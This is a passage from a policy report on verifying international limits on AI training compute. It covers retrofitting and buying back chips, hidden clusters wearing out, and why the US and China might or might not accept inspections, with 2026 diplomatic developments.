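Adding a processor to existing equipment is faster than waiting for new AI chips with built-in protections. The added processor can be much simpler and slower than an AI chip, so it's easier to make in large numbers. The new chips would first have to be designed, and it would then take over a year of production before they made up most of the world's computing power. Some of the network taps and power sensors that Baker and colleagues describe could also be added to existing equipment.

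These proposals address Shavit's worry that old chips can't be modified, but not his worry that they can't be found, because a technician still has to get to a chip to install a device. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the chips must first be found through declarations, intelligence work or whistleblowers. Retrofits therefore make declared chips easier to check but don't change the number of hidden ones.

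The MIRI draft would require chipmakers to include location tracking in any software update that improves a chip's performance or security, so nobody would have to visit the chip to add it. But owners can refuse the update, and Scher and colleagues don't expect the protections in current chips to withstand attack by a state. They see such tracking mainly as a way to find chips held by individuals and companies.

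### Buying chips back

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could also buy people's chips and put them in a monitored site, or offer owners benefits such as cheap electricity for housing their chips there while keeping ownership. Governments could buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret.

Buying the chips wouldn't cost much by the AI industry's standards. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. They expect payments to be most useful for clusters of around 16 to 100 H100s, which are the hardest to find by other means. A small company has little reason to hide an old server that it can sell at a fair price.

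The owners most likely to accept a buy-back offer are those who weren't going to break the rules. A smuggler will sell only if the government pays more than the black market, and one reported order for smuggled H100s came to $50,000 per chip. A state that wants to keep a secret cluster has no reason to sell at any price. Buy-backs can therefore reduce the number of chips in private hands, but they do little to reassure one government that another is complying. Scher and colleagues rate them as only somewhat useful for international verification, for clusters of every size.

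### Waiting for old chips to wear out

Old chips that governments can't find may stay in use longer than their usual lifespan suggests. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically have a life of only a few years. That figure partly reflects companies replacing working chips when newer ones do more for the same money. A violator who can't buy new chips without attracting attention would keep the old ones running.

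The 419 interruptions in Meta's training of Llama 3 give a rough upper limit on how quickly H100s might fail. If each had destroyed a chip, the run would have lost 2.6% of its 16,384 H100s in 54 days, or about 16% a year. The real figure was probably much lower, since technicians can repair many faults.

Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100s and loses 16% of them every year. The table compares the remaining chips with a world stock that starts at 33 million H100-equivalents. In the slow case, the stock grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, which is how fast computing power per dollar is increasing, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. The stock would grow at roughly this rate if the world kept replacing its chips without increasing its spending. In the fast case, the stock grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, as it did between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

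| Years | Hidden H100s still working | Share of world stock, slow growth | Share of world stock, fast growth | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 2.9 days |
| 3 | 59,000 | 0.08% | 0.01% | 4.9 days |
| 5 | 42,000 | 0.03% | 0.001% | 7 days |

After five years, the hidden chips are a negligible share of the world's computing power, even in the slow case. But they can still complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a week. A FLOP limit applies to the total computation in a run, which doesn't depend on how many chips others have.

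Chip ageing helps enforcement more if the limit is high. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in one year takes about 79,000 H100s, and at this rate of loss the hidden stock would fall below that number after about 16 months. The violator could still train for longer than a year, although the cluster would keep shrinking.

Better algorithms could easily outweigh these losses. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, 42,000 H100s in five years could do the work of about 10 million today. Two-thirds of the remaining hidden chips would have to fail every year to cancel out that progress.

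Shavit was more hopeful about ageing, and thought old chips might gradually matter less as new ones became more powerful. He also thought the most concerning runs would probably be those near the frontier, which need many chips that inspectors can monitor. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart suggest that if governments only worry about the most capable systems of the day, it may be enough to watch whoever has the most computing power. Both arguments work for a limit that rises with the frontier, but not for a fixed one, because a hidden cluster can carry on after declared developers have to stop.

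### Why delay makes the problem larger

The number of chips that governments would have to find grows every year. In 2023, Shavit used an example with 10 million chips, which he described as more than five times the world's stock in 2022. That implies a 2022 stock of fewer than 2 million, compared with tens of millions now. If governments always missed 0.5% of the stock, they would miss 165,000 H100-equivalents out of 33 million, and 429,000 a year later if the stock grew by a factor of 2.6.

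Scher and colleagues add that large secret government data centers probably don't exist yet, but that states may build them as they come to see AI as strategically important. A state that expects an agreement also has time to hide chips before it takes effect. Inspectors would then have to look for deliberately hidden chips as well as lost ones.

The usual reply is that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones. If the stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, 62% of it will be less than a year old and 94% less than three years old. An agreement that tracked every new chip from the factory would therefore cover almost the whole stock within three years. But the other 6% would be the 33 million H100-equivalents that existed at the start, minus any that had failed. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China limit the production of new chips. If they did, the old chips would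 remain a larger share of the stock for longer.

Tracking could begin before an agreement does, so that inspectors don't have to search later for chips that already have a reliable record of their owner and location. Shavit argues that the sooner chipmakers add security features, the more chips will have them. Scher and Thiergart recommended that the United States follow resales of H100s closely throughout 2025.

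The date when chip tracking begins may matter more than the date when governments sign an agreement. Suppose tracking is perfect once it starts, but governments never find 0.5% of the chips sold before then. Under an agreement that took effect in mid-2029, about 165,000 H100-equivalents would be missing if tracking had started in mid-2026, and about 2.9 million if it started only when the agreement took effect.

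## Whether the United States and China would grant the access assumed

Almost every method of checking AI chips needs a government's consent at some point, and the feasibility studies mostly assume it will be given. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, examines when the United States and China would have reason to consent.

### A duty to declare instead of a cap

Daley reasons from a reference case that he calls deliberately demanding. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips, and accept monitoring of it. The agreement would prohibit large runs only if a party failed to declare them or refused monitoring. National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both countries would compare the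 records with lists of chips. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for "managed access", a visit under agreed restrictions.

Under an agreement to give warning, a state that declares a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP may complete it, and its rival learns of the run early enough to respond. Daley calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", but it is also easier to accept, because the parties can keep making progress as long as they don't surprise each other.

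The United States and China would need to grant nearly as much access to verify an agreement to declare large training runs as to verify a ban on them, since checking that the list is complete requires the same search for hidden runs. The Verifier would only avoid measuring exactly how much compute a declared run used. A missed violation would also do less harm, since the honest side would have kept training in the meantime.

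Daley thinks this bargain is plausible if both states expect to go on developing AI, if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency race to catch up would cost more than concealment could gain. A state that is behind would welcome warning in any case. A state in the lead would refuse if it thought its lead could become permanent. Roughly, the leader should accept monitoring only if:

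value of being warned > (drop in its chance of a lasting lead) × (value of a lasting lead)

Suppose a government values a lasting lead at 100 units and being warned at 5. If declaring its training runs lowers its chance of a lasting lead by 2 percentage points, it should accept monitoring, because it loses 2 units and gains 5. If the drop is 10 points, it loses 10 units and should refuse. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the contest would value a lasting lead at far more than 100, so even a tiny drop would be too much, and better sensors would not change its decision.

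### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Two governments that both want warning may still fail to agree on inspections. Daley takes the reason from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who tried in 2019 to explain why arms control is so rare. A state has to see enough of its rival's activities to judge whether the rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is therefore possible only if:

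least access that shows compliance ≤ most access the inspected state can safely grant

The conflict is worst when outsiders can't see enough on their own and when permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how dual-use technology affects cooperation between states, and Daley borrows its comparison of missiles with biological weapons. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets.

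A large AI data center is about as visible from outside as a missile base, but inspecting the inside could expose secrets, as it can with a fermenter. To check whether a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data they exchange. From the same information, they could learn how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings are used for national-security work and how a leading company organizes its training. This problem is greatest for the proposals that could start soonest. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, relies on inspectors who review the code.

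Daley's central claim is that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Software that detects a forbidden run in a stream of readings can also extract other information. A series of innocuous reports may reveal how often a company starts new experiments, and a record of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. The Verifier can also keep the data, so the inspected government has to consider what a future AI system might find in them. The government therefore hands over less, which leaves the other side less certain of compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard, which requires more access.

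The last step has a precedent in the nuclear test ban talks. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity does weaken the tremor, but estimates of how well this would work in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the ban.

Better monitoring can help or hurt, depending on whether it reduces the access a Verifier needs by more or less than it reduces the access the inspected state will tolerate. Suppose a Verifier needs access of 60 on a scale of 100 and the state tolerates 70. Better software then reduces what the Verifier needs to 50. If the state becomes nervous and lowers its tolerance to 60, the margin is still 10. If it lowers its tolerance to 45, no agreement is possible. Daley has no measurements of either effect and claims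 only that a stronger monitor can narrow the space for agreement.

The usual reply is that privacy-preserving checks, such as the hashes and trusted clusters in Shavit's design and the Oxford report, would reveal little more to the Verifier than whether the Prover had passed. A power meter of the kind Kimpson and colleagues recommend takes at least 172,800 readings a day. A sealed device that analyzed these readings on site could send out just one yes or no a day, indicating whether it had found undeclared training.

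Daley accepts that this is the right direction. He wants mechanisms to have "filterability", which means that the answer about compliance can be separated from all other information and that the inspected state can verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. But he regards it as conjecture that monitoring of AI computing can achieve this against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, which cover much less than a whole agreement would. A cryptographic proof limits only what the proof itself reveals, and an intelligence agency can still combine the result with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers.

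Some of the sensitive information is what the agreement is meant to reveal. If a country declares that it will start a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP next month, its rival learns something valuable, and encryption can't hide that information without removing the advance warning the declaration provides.

### Four kinds of party

How much access a Verifier keeps also depends on how the other side behaves after signing. In the table, each method is assumed to work as designed, which is optimistic for several of them.

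| Method | Willing party | Covert cheat | Party that obstructs | Party that withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, taps and re-execution on declared chips | Work, apart from false alarms | Work if they withstand disguise | Work until the party withholds data | Stop |
| On-site inspections | Work | Work for declared chips | Work where inspectors get in | Stop |
| Sales records and chip tracking | Work | Can reveal missing chips | Foreign suppliers' records remain | Foreign suppliers' records remain |
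| Satellites and intelligence | Support the declaration | Can find large hidden sites | Still work | Still work |
| Whistleblowers | Rarely needed | Can reveal hidden sites | Still possible, at greater risk | Still possible, at greater risk |
| Interconnect limits in network equipment | Work | Work if tampering is visible | Stay in place, but inspectors may not be able to check them | Cause a delay until technicians remove them |

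A willing party keeps the rules and wants others to believe that it does, as South Africa did when it opened its nuclear records. The main danger with such a party is a false alarm that damages trust. A covert cheat admits inspectors and hopes they find nothing. Good checks on declared chips push the cheat towards undeclared chips, for which the Verifier has only the methods in the middle rows of the table.

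An obstructing party stays in the agreement but postpones visits, closes rooms or withholds records, always citing a reason such as a military secret. Shavit's rule that refusal indicates guilt is too simple, because honest governments have military secrets too. Suppose a Verifier puts the chance of cheating at 20%, and expects a cheating state to refuse 60% of visits and an honest state to refuse 20%. One refusal raises the chance of cheating to 43%, which is hardly enough for an accusation. If better privacy protections meant that an honest state refused only 2% of visits, the same refusal would raise the chance to 88%. Protecting secrets therefore makes states more likely to consent and makes obstruction stronger evidence of cheating.

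Once a party withdraws openly, the concern shifts from detection to how quickly that party can use the chips it has kept. With a million H100s at 40% utilization, it could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in seven hours and one of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. The Verifier still has the party's old declarations of where the chips were and may be able to stop deliveries of new ones. An open withdrawal still provides the warning that some agreements are meant to give, but under a cap it ends the restraint that the other side was relying on, possibly after that side has held back for years.

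Daley recommends escalating consequences, such as extra inspections or suspended market access. These would let governments respond to obstruction without ending the agreement, though they would matter much less to a state that had already decided to leave.

### What the two governments had agreed by November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry reported a first discussion in September, as part of trade negotiations. On September 25, the White House announced a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. Both governments described the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, in statements quoted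 in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

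The US-China AI talks and the planned incident channel show real willingness to talk, but they are very weak evidence that either government would accept inspectors, because nothing announced so far involves any. In an incident channel, each government chooses what to report about itself. Even this limited sharing raises the conflict between transparency and security. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. He adds that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. In mid-November, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

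The plan most relevant to verification is an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent described it in a speech on November 10, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Sharing these methods is very different from letting a rival test the models.

American leaders also still reject limits. On the day he met Xi, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Bessent said in May that the two countries could hold talks because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), and in November that American companies had to stay ahead. These statements are consistent with Daley's leader,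 which risks little by talking but may have a lot to lose by disclosing its training runs. But they don't prove that Washington would refuse inspections. Trump had firmly opposed regulation before he announced the guardrails, so his position can change quickly.

The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but that no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a Chinese AI company during development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed evaluators with such a role, but US regulations don't require them. A treaty that placed foreign monitors in either country's data centers would therefore give them much more access than domestic independent evaluators can demand.

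The dispute over chips also makes a first declaration harder. On November 16, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent reports few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 because China is trying to build its own chips. Foreign suppliers' sales records may therefore cover a shrinking share of China's chips. An honest Chinese declaration would have to list smuggled chips, whose owners have little reason to come forward unless the United States promises not to use the list to enforce its export controls.

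### Calls to slow down and to develop verification

An agreement has some support inside the industry. In the 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. Some of the people whose work inspectors would monitor therefore favor slowing down, but they can't grant access on behalf of their employers or governments.

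Fist, Khan and colleagues responded to the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they want the government to prepare for it, because the form they prefer would be impossible without preparation. One of their seven policy areas is faster development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other. Another is extending the American lead over China, which they expect to give the United States more time and more leverage in negotiations.

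These two aims could work against each other. By Daley's reasoning, a longer lead makes the United States less interested in reciprocal warning. It may also put off China. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that Washington would need a credible threat to get a mutual agreement. Amodei combined his call for pacing with proposals to block chip sales to China, and the Chinese foreign ministry responded by criticizing "threat narratives". Zhao interprets this as an objection to Amodei's framing, not as a position on any particular mechanism.

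NIPP, an American defense think tank, rejects the whole approach. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that methods for counting and capping weapons don't suit it. It also thinks China would benefit if everyone else slowed down while China tried to speed up. A trustworthy way to detect Chinese violations would answer only the second objection.

Governments could develop and test verification methods before deciding whether to grant access. Daley cites the precedent of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or separate national ones. For example, American and Chinese engineers could test a power monitor on a cluster in a third country and measure both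 what it detects and what information it leaks. Neither government would have to open its own data centers, and both would better understand what they were being asked to accept.
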